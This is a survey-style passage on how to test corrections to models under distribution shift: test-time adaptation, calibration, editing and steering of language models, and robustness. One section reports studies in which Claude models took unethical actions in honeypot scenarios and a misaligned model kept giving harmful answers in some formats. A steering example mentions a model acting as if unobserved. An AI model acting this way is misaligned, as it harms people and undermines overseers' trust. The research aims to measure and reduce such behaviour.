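*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, and that the best reset interval will vary from case to case. The drop is a serious problem where a short lapse is dangerous. An average over millions of images would hide it, but a tester can reveal it by reporting the lowest accuracy over any short stretch of the stream. RDumb is still a good baseline despite these objections, since a more elaborate method should at least beat it.

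### Batch size, class order and mixtures

A tester should vary at least five conditions of the stream.

| Condition | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Batch size | One image, a few images, and 64 or more |
| Class balance and order | Shuffled, dominated by some classes, and one class at a time |
| Mixture of corruptions | One at a time, changing gradually, and shuffled together |
| Length | One pass through the corruptions, and at least ten |
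| Resets | None, at each change of corruption, and at fixed intervals |

Larger batches give better estimates of the mean and variance, but they also mean fewer updates for the same number of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared batches of 32, 128 and 512 on six corruptions. With new statistics alone, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.4% and then 83.6%. TENT's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%, then fell to 84.8%. To separate the two effects, a tester could hold the number of updates fixed while changing the batch size. Batch size can also change which method performs best. Cygert and colleagues found that AdaContrast lost its lead with larger batches.

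Class order can do much more damage. If a batch contains only dogs, its mean reflects what dogs look like as well as the corruption, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence that the images show dogs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* using PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They updated the batch statistics of a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs and averaged its predictions over each image and its mirror image. This worked well whether the images were grouped by style or the styles were mixed. When the images were grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted model.

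The order of the test data can also change how methods rank. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares four ways of arranging the same video clips. In one of its two transfer tests, BATCLIP, a method for adapting CLIP, narrowly beats the paper's own method on random batches but falls far behind when clips of the same class arrive together. Consecutive video frames often show the same objects, so random order is less realistic for many users.

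Mixed shifts in collected images gave a similar result to the shuffled ImageNet-C test above. Rusak and colleagues (2021) found that entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling helped on tissue slides from a new hospital, where the shift was consistent, but not on two datasets that mixed several kinds of shift.

Some recent papers already vary several conditions together. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) tests every method one image at a time on shuffled and class-by-class streams, with and without a reset at each corruption, and averages ten runs. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) also tests balanced and class-skewed streams, each with and without resets, and includes the unadapted model in the comparison.

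### Choosing when to adapt

If adaptation helps on some batches and harms others, a developer could try to use it only where it helps. Zhang and colleagues built PORTAL, a system that makes this choice for each batch. It collects predictions from the unadapted model and several alternatives, obtains the correct labels for a few images, and uses those labels to pick one set of predictions.

On the class-by-class PACS stream, PORTAL reached 51.3%, nearly 29 points better than always adapting but only 0.4 points better than never adapting. Almost all of its benefit there therefore came from avoiding harmful adaptation. Choosing when to apply a good correction can also lose some of its benefit. In an ImageNet-C test, always using an updated model gained 1.41 points, while choosing when to use it gained 0.59.

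PORTAL needs labels from the test stream, so the test corruption becomes a development corruption in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues limit the problem in their main comparisons by dividing each batch into images eligible for labelling and images used for scoring. In one PACS experiment, the gain was 2.26 points when the score included the labelled images and 1.79 when it excluded them.

They also checked how an update affects later predictions. Keeping an update raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points and lowered it on the next by 0.20. A test that scored only the current batch would have missed this drop, which was almost as large as the gain.

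### Separate columns for adapted models

Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting three scores for every model: without adaptation, after adapting on batches of eight images, and after adapting on a large set of images. Their mean corruption error (mCE) results show why a single score isn't enough.

| ResNet-50 trained with | No adaptation | Batches of 8 | Large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
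| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

ANT does better than AugMix without adaptation, but worse when both are adapted. The adapted ordinary network beats the unadapted ANT network, but only because it has seen the test images. Comparisons between base models are therefore fair only within a column. The gain from adaptation is the difference between columns for the same base model.

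The columns also need to show what information each method received. Wang and colleagues listed the training and test data that each competing method used, and the same can be done for the methods here.

| Method | Test images it learns from | Other data | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | The current batch | None beyond the stored statistics | None |
| TENT | All so far | None | None |
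| EATA | Those that pass its filters | Some clean images | None |
| RDumb | Mainly those since the last reset | None | None |
| PORTAL | Depends on the alternatives offered | None required for choosing | A few in some batches |

Details in such a table can reveal a leak of test data. EATA uses clean images to estimate which weights are important, and Guha Majumdar and Saha took 4,000 such images from the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the same photographs, so EATA used clean versions of images they later tested it on. The effect was probably negligible because EATA hardly adapted, but using clean training images would have avoided the problem.

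Studies should report accuracy on clean images after adaptation and the number of runs in which the model collapsed alongside the adapted score. Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to severity-5 corruptions by minimising entropy. Even after they restored suitable statistics for clean images, its clean accuracy was 68.0%, down from 74.2%. The number of collapsed runs matters because an average over runs can hide one total failure. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports both results. Its test keeps the same 50 classes dominant through five passes over the corruptions. With batches of only two images, none of its three runs collapsed, and the final clean error was 20.3%.

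## Corrections to a model's confidence

Image classifiers usually give each answer a confidence, the probability they assign to the category they pick. A clinic might act on a diagnosis made with 95% confidence but send one made with 60% confidence to a specialist. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels.

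The usual correction for poor calibration rescales the model's outputs without changing its answers. Accuracy therefore stays the same on every corruption, even if the correction makes calibration much worse.

### Expected calibration error

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n answers into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

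ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. It ignores direction, so a tester should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

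ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, and a useless model can score perfectly. With ten equally common categories, a model that answers "dog" every time with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, uses ECE only as a secondary measure. Its main measures are log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right category), and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others.

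It's also best to calculate ECE separately for each corruption, because overconfidence on foggy images and underconfidence on bright ones can cancel out when the images share a bin.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier produces a score z_k for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T, the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ over categories j of exp(z_j / T)

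A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images kept out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared this method with more elaborate ones and found it was often the most effective.

For example, a classifier with two categories might always give its top category a score 3 higher than the other on clean images. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%, but only 80% of its answers are right. The best temperature lowers confidence to 80%, which requires 3/T = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so T is about 2.16. Fog might then reduce the gap between the scores from 3 to 2 and accuracy to 60%.

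| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Foggy | 60% | 88% | 72% |

All the answers in each row have the same confidence, so the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling removes the ECE on clean images but only lowers it from 28 to 12 points on foggy ones. Removing it on foggy images would require a temperature of about 4.9.

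### Why clean data can't supply the right temperature

In the example, fog lowered accuracy by 20 points and the original confidence by only 7. A developer could not find either number from the clean images. Even a developer who knew how much accuracy would fall could not work out the right temperature, because the drop in confidence depends on the kind of shift.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found that two shifts can lower a model's accuracy equally but lower its confidence by different amounts. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, such as "dog" from certain breeds, and tested the networks on subtypes absent from training. They also tested them on corrupted images of the familiar subtypes, interpolating between severities to match the accuracy lost on the new subtypes. On average over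 four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9.

On the largest dataset, a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes left an expected calibration error of 1.4 points on those subtypes. On new subtypes, it reduced the error from 21.7 points to 17.8. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes closed most of the gap between the two groups, but fitting it requires labelled examples of the new subtypes.

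Researchers have known about the underlying problem since at least 2019, when Ovadia, Nado and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images and tested them on 16 corruptions at five strengths (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*). The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the corrupted test sets, in points. The last column shows results for the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks, without temperature scaling.

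| Dataset | Quartile | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Lower | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | Upper | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling lowered every quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it lowered the upper quartile by the smallest proportion (38% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet). On altered data about online advertisements, it raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

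Temperature scaling can do little to improve calibration under a severe shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, fitting each temperature on 400 clean images. Artificial cloud at severity 3 reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34%. On the cloudy images, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points for models pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures, and from 24.1 to 25.1 for general-purpose models. A developer could not have used the clean images to pick the model that would be best calibrated under cloud, because the models' ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images had a Kendall correlation of only 0.07.

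Confidence also became a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. Discarding the least confident 10% of answers normally raises accuracy on the rest, but Lehmann and colleagues found that this benefit almost disappeared as severity rose. Changing the temperature does little to fix this, because it leaves the answers in much the same order of confidence.

### Six models on 97 shifted test sets

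Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that temperature scaling can make a model worse. They compared three established ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They tested temperature scaling and three more flexible corrections on each model: a weighted mixture that includes temperature-scaled probabilities, isotonic regression (which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy) and splines (which fit a smooth curve).

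Every method was fitted on a tenth of ImageNet's clean validation photographs, and corrupted copies of those photographs were excluded from the test. The shifted test sets were photographs altered by 19 types of corruption at five severities, plus two sets of collected photographs, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is especially hard for that network.

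On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, had found that the most recent models at the time were among the best calibrated, and this result complicates that finding. Temperature scaling fixed most of the problem, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 points, while ViT's fell from 3.8 to 2.1.

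For the newer models, the corrections still helped at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit then shrank quickly. All four methods made EVA's calibration worse at severities 4 and 5. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 at severity 5. Results on the collected photographs were similar. The corrections improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on the harder ImageNet-A, and they worsened EVA's even on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both sets, while Swin hardly changed.

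The correction probably does harm by removing underconfidence that had offset the loss of accuracy under shift. Suppose a two-category model has 82% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean images, and 77% confidence and 75% accuracy in fog. A temperature of 0.69, fitted on the clean images, raises its confidence on them to 90%, which matches its accuracy. The same temperature raises its confidence in fog to 85% and its ECE there from 2 to 10 points.

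The newer models still had lower ECEs than the older ones after correction, even under severe shift. Their advantage may depend on pretraining with similar images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, corrupting the images raised both models' ECE, as it usually does.

### Fitting on unrelated images

A developer can make the fitted temperature more cautious by including images from outside the model's task, known as out-of-distribution data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this with 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts were natural ones, such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from other hospitals and wildlife pictures from other places. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

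1. Collect labelled images from the model's usual distribution.
2. Add photographs of textures, about a tenth as many.
3. Label each texture with an equal probability for every category.
4. Fit one temperature to the combined set.

They did the same with isotonic regression and with a method that combines it with temperature scaling. They also tested EBS, which sets a temperature for each image, both with the textures it is designed to use and without them. The networks had been trained with five losses: ordinary cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, and the last two together. All except ordinary cross-entropy discourage overconfidence during training.

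For single networks trained from scratch, calibrators fitted with textures gave the best results under shift on all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent and did at least as well as EBS. Before correction, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but after correction no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

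Roschewitz and colleagues checked these differences with a Friedman test, which ranks every combination of loss and calibrator within each pairing of task and network design. They then used a Nemenyi test to find which combinations differed. Under shift, calibrators fitted with textures differed significantly from those fitted without them, but not from each other. The tests probably overstate the certainty about new shifts, because they treat the 48 pairings as separate observations even though the six network designs share each task's shifts. The agreement across all eight tasks is stronger evidence, because it would occur less than 1% of the time if textures made no difference.

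The textures work by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on everything. In the fog example, suppose the developer adds ten textures for every 100 clean images, and the model is equally confident on both. The best confidence on this set is (100 × 80% + 10 × 50%) / 110, or 77%, which gives a temperature of 2.45. Confidence on foggy images falls from 72% to 69%, closer to the accuracy of 60%, but the ECE on clean images rises from zero to almost 3 points. If the tester weights the two ECEs by how common each kind of image is, the textures help only when more than about 55% of images are foggy.

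Real models show the same trade-off. On several tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrators fitted with textures did worse, sometimes much worse, on unshifted images. Lehmann and colleagues saw a similar effect with a Gaussian-process classifier, which roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Textures often made calibration worse for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, probably because averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging.

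### A clean-data method that did better under shift

Exposure to other data isn't the only way to improve on a single temperature. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use a temperature that depends on the image:

T(x) = a × (1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the share of calibration images on which the model was no more confident than it is on image x, and a and b are two fitted numbers. They fitted the method, QaTS, on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested it on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the average ECE in points for a vision transformer. HFE is an earlier method that needs samples from each shift it will be used on.

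| Severity | No correction | Temperature scaling | QaTS | HFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 3.35 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 5.42 | 9.42 |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 9.89 | 15.62 |

QaTS beat HFE without seeing any shifted data. This may be because its formula raises the temperature when q(x) falls, which happens if corruption makes the model less confident. The method may therefore help less with shifts that barely affect confidence, such as Su and colleagues' new subtypes. Temperature scaling was also a weak baseline here, because it left an ECE of 9.43 points even on clean images.

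Clean data are a poor guide to how flexible a calibrator should be. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced their straight-line formula with one made of ten segments, the ECE on clean images was almost identical (2.25 against 2.26 points), but at severity 5 it rose from 9.89 to 10.64. On one of Su and colleagues' datasets, a method that adjusts each category separately had an ECE of 25.3 points on new subtypes, compared with 19.6 for a single temperature.

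### Holding out the exposure data

HFE uses samples from each target shift, so those shifts are not held out. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes a method that learns from several domains, or sources of data, so a fair test needs a domain the method did not learn from. A developer who uses corrupted images for exposure should reserve whole families of corruptions for the test, as when choosing any other setting, and test on different photographs.

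Textures are unrelated to most natural shifts, but they could resemble patterned corruptions such as ImageNet-C-bar's plasma noise. Measuring the distance between their features would show whether they do. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the features of textures and test images, and found that textures helped even on medical tasks, where the features were far apart.

The amount of exposure also needs to be chosen on shifts that are not used for testing. Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% by comparing ECE for different amounts on both the unshifted and shifted test sets. This single choice probably had little effect on the comparison between calibrators, but it means the shifted sets were not fully held out.

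To show what exposure adds, a tester can report the ECE on each held-out corruption under four conditions: no correction, a temperature fitted on clean images, one fitted with the exposure images, and one fitted on labelled images with the test corruption. The last is an oracle that shows how much a single temperature could achieve. In the fog example, the four values are 28, 12, 9 and 0 points, so the textures remove only 3 of the 12 points left by the clean-data temperature.

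## Edits and steering applied to language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fog and blur have no direct counterpart in text, so testing a correction to a language model requires holding out other kinds of distribution shift.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the sentence "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The right answer stays the same under all these changes:

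| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Which city does Mauritius have as its capital?" |
| Prompt template | The same question after a page of instructions |
| Context | A travel article that leads up to the name of the capital |
| Language | The question in Korean |
| Task | A question about the capital of the country where the dodo lived |
| Answer format | Four cities to choose from |

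These shifts have no standard severity scale, and a rewritten question can accidentally change the meaning, so someone should check a sample by hand.

### Changing weights and adding vectors

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) describes model editing as using one input and its desired output to change a model's response to that input and its rephrasings, without affecting unrelated inputs. If W is a matrix of the model's weights, the edited matrix is

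W′ = W + Δ

Methods differ in how they find Δ. LoRA fine-tunes with less memory and compute by restricting Δ to the product of two thin matrices. MEMIT first computes an internal vector that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the weights of several layers to produce roughly that vector.

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector v to the model's internal activations h at a chosen layer:

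h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength. Developers often build v from questions x that each have one answer showing the desired behaviour (y₊) and one that doesn't (y₋):

v = average over questions of [h(x, y₊) − h(x, y₋)]

Tests of edits usually measure reliability on the edited prompt, generalization to rephrasings and locality on unrelated prompts. These three kinds of prompts resemble the repair, generalization and drawdown sets for image models. The tests also have a similar gap, because rephrasing is often the only distribution shift they include.

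### Learning from one simple example

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test. The developer gets one simple example of each fact or behaviour, and the test uses only more complex text. For capitals, the model is trained on a simple sentence stating the capital and then must complete a paragraph about the country. It succeeds if it gives the right name a probability of at least 20%, since many other continuations are also reasonable. Five more datasets cover chief executives, recently prominent people and things, stereotypes, gendered pronouns and difficult verb forms.

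The test also limits how far the edited model may depart from the base model. If L is the average loss on general text (the negative log probability of the actual text), the edit must satisfy

L(edited) / L(base) ≤ 1 + ε

The table shows the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, for GPT-J. This six-billion-parameter model succeeded on 40.2% of the tests before editing. Sense fine-tuning edits a much smaller model that stores several adjustable vectors for each word, then adds the resulting change in the smaller model's predictions to GPT-J's predictions.

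| Allowed rise in loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +11.5 | +10.8 | +8.3 |
| 0.01% | +2.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

A different method is best at each limit, so a comparison without a fixed limit could favour any of them. For image models, the equivalent would be capping the loss of clean accuracy before comparing corrections.

An edit can damage a model's performance on closely related text even when the average loss is small. Hewitt and colleagues therefore added hard negatives, such as paragraphs where the correct continuation is a different city in the same country. On the smaller model, sense fine-tuning hurt performance on these more than the other two methods did, except under the strictest limit.

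Hewitt and colleagues chose each method's settings on one set of examples and tested them on another. Both sets used the same kind of complex text, however, so the final test used new examples of the same type of shift.

A method's measured benefit also depends on the information it is given. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, MEMIT improved success on capitals by only 2.7 points when it received plain text, but by 21.0 points when the researchers also marked the words that named the subject. A test that supplies these markings would overstate the benefit to a developer who doesn't have them.

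### Tests that leak the right answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test of edits with a more realistic one. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and tried six editing methods on three models. They tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing. Average success was 95.6% under the usual test and 38.9% under the more realistic one. Success also fell on two older benchmarks, from about 96% to 44% and 56%, so little of the difference comes from the new questions.

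Much of the difference comes from giving the model part of the right answer. Under teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one. For a question x with the correct answer y₁, y₂, and so on, the two ways of producing token t are:

teacher forcing: ŷ_t = most likely token after x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)
free generation: ŷ_t = most likely token after x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_(t−1)

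For example, QAEdit includes a question about whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model might predict the wrong first name but still predict "Coppola" once the tester has supplied "Horacio". If each name is one token, the model scores 50%, although its answer would have been wrong without the tester's help.

The usual test also cuts off the model's output at the length of the target answer, which leaks that length and hides any later mistakes. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first two words matched the target, so the test would miss the error in the rest.

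The researchers measured these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in per cent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME is the predecessor of MEMIT, and WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
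| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Correct earlier tokens no longer supplied | 80.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Answer judged by another language model | 75.1 | 78.3 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Correct length no longer supplied | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The two leaks account for about 31 of the 43 points that ROME loses. GRACE has a different problem. Its edits work almost perfectly on the exact question used to make them but often fail under a new template, and it loses 59 points when instructions are added to the prompt.

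The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. When the model has to stop by itself, FT-M scores 52.8% with the added instructions and 20.2% without them. The instructions apparently help the model end its answer, so a more realistic prompt doesn't always make the test harder.

The final score also combines two abilities, recalling the fact and stopping after stating it. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, which is a fault but not a failure to learn the fact. A tester can separate the two by also reporting how often the right answer appears anywhere in the output.

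All these results come from single edits, with the original model restored after each one. After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M averaged 40.5% on QAEdit under the realistic test, and the other methods averaged under 3%. As with test-time adaptation, restoring the original model each time can hide damage that builds up in use.

### Editing tests in 2026

The criticism of teacher forcing still applies. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in editing tests, and *KLOD* (2026), which introduces a new editing method, uses it for its main scores. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that teacher forcing overstates how usable an edit is. That paper also tests edited facts in multiple-choice and multi-step reasoning questions, which cover two of the shifts in the first table.

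An evaluation can still leak the answer's length without teacher forcing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores text that the model generates itself, but sets the output length to that of the old or new answer, whichever is longer. Using the same output length for every question would avoid this.

Teacher forcing can also mislead developers during training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that teach a model several facts from one passage. Later facts seem easier to learn because the earlier text makes them easier to guess. The edited model then has difficulty recalling them without the passage, so developers should test each fact separately.

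### How steering varies between inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's attitudes or personality. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers measured the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other. They repeated this for seven values of the steering multiplier λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line, called the steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

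Steerability varied widely between inputs, which the average did not show. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when building the vectors. A tester should report how many inputs the vector steered in each direction, as with paired gains for image models.

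Tan and colleagues created a shift by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For example, a vector built to make a model act as if nobody was watching might be tested after a message telling the model that people were watching. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B), but steering was weaker on average after the shift. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because developers often want steering to produce behaviour that the prompt doesn't already encourage.

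To measure transfer from prompt A to prompt B, they used relative steerability:

steerability on B of the vector built on A / steerability on B of the vector built on B

The retained share instead divides the vector's effect on B by its effect on A. If a vector's steerability is 2 on A and 1 on B, and a vector built on B also reaches 1 there, relative steerability is 100% but the retained share is 50%. The retained share shows that a user would lose half of the original effect on B, and the relative steerability shows that building a new vector there wouldn't help.

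*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better when the differences h(x, y₊) − h(x, y₋) point in similar directions across the training questions. A developer can check this before running any test, so it may serve as an early warning that steering will be unreliable.

### Steering across hints, languages and formats

One experiment suggests that the setting where a steering vector is used can matter more than the setting where it was built. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and tried to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning by steering them. They built transfer matrices for four kinds of hint and three question sets.

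Only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to steering. With one kind of hint, steering raised its rate of mentioning the hint by 26 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but by only 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Vectors built in other settings worked about as well as those built for the test setting. Relative steerability would therefore look good, but a developer who saw the 26-point gain on MMLU could still overestimate the gain on GPQA.

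Each test had only 129 to 165 questions, so small differences between vectors could easily go unnoticed. If steering changed the result on a fifth of 150 questions, a 6-point gain would have a standard error of about 3.6 points.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. They measured transfer from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with the same ratio as the retained share. The intended effect often survived under new prompts, but side effects tended to grow, with answers becoming less fluent and less relevant to the request. A test that measured only the target behaviour would have missed these side effects.

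No steering method in the comparison had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. A steering test should therefore include the unsteered model, prompted for the desired behaviour, as a baseline.

Which vector works better can also depend on the language and format of the questions it came from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors, built from the parts of a network that most affect its answers, with concept vectors, built from the parts that represent a concept similarly across formats. Function vectors had the larger effect when both came from open-ended English questions. When they came from French or multiple-choice questions, concept vectors more often still had a positive effect.

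### Safety fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correction that overfits to its test. The team at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude models from taking unethical actions in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that offer the model a harmful way to reach its goal. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on acceptable responses to about 10,000 similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

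They then trained the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations, which were less similar to the honeypots, worked as well on the honeypots as about 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on honeypot-like scenarios had improved the honeypot score without a matching improvement on held-out audit measures.

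The audit is more convincing evidence of transfer than the honeypot scores, because the team used those scores to compare many versions of its training data. The honeypots therefore influenced development even when the model never trained on them.

*SIGMA* (2026) also reports that a model's average rate of misbehaviour in longer tasks, where it acted as an agent, fell from 79.1% to 3.8% after the model was trained only on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas.

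A held-out set for safety fine-tuning should also include prompts that resemble the data behind the original fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took a model that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad examples and fine-tuned it on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Harmful answers almost disappeared on standard questions, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the requested answer format resembled the bad examples. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would contain no harmful ones about two times in three, so detecting the remaining harmful behavior takes many more samples as well as the right prompts.

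## From held-out corruptions to use in the world

Developers who test on held-out corruptions usually want to know how well a correction will work on real inputs. A new camera, another country or an unusual style of picture can change those inputs in ways that no program imitates. Labelled examples of such natural shifts are expensive to collect, so developers often test on corruptions instead. Researchers have disagreed about how well this works.

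### Effective robustness

The largest comparison is by Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks.

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too, so higher accuracy under shift may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori and colleagues separate the two with effective robustness:

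ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the expected accuracy under the shift for an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. To estimate β, they rescaled both accuracies with a logit function and fitted a straight line to the results from 78 models trained without any robustness method.

Suppose ordinary models with 76% standard accuracy typically score 64% under a shift, and those with 78% typically score 66%. If a correction raises a model's standard accuracy from 76% to 78% and its shifted accuracy from 64% to 67%, the model gains 3 points under the shift. Only 1 of those points is effective robustness, because the higher standard accuracy accounts for the other 2.

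A developer needs to report how a change affects accuracy as well as its effective robustness, since effective robustness can be positive even when the change makes a model less accurate. One of the natural-shift tests scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

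### The weak link to natural shifts

ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, gave the clearest result. Standard accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy on it almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even they scored at most about two points higher than predicted. Another model trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than predicted.

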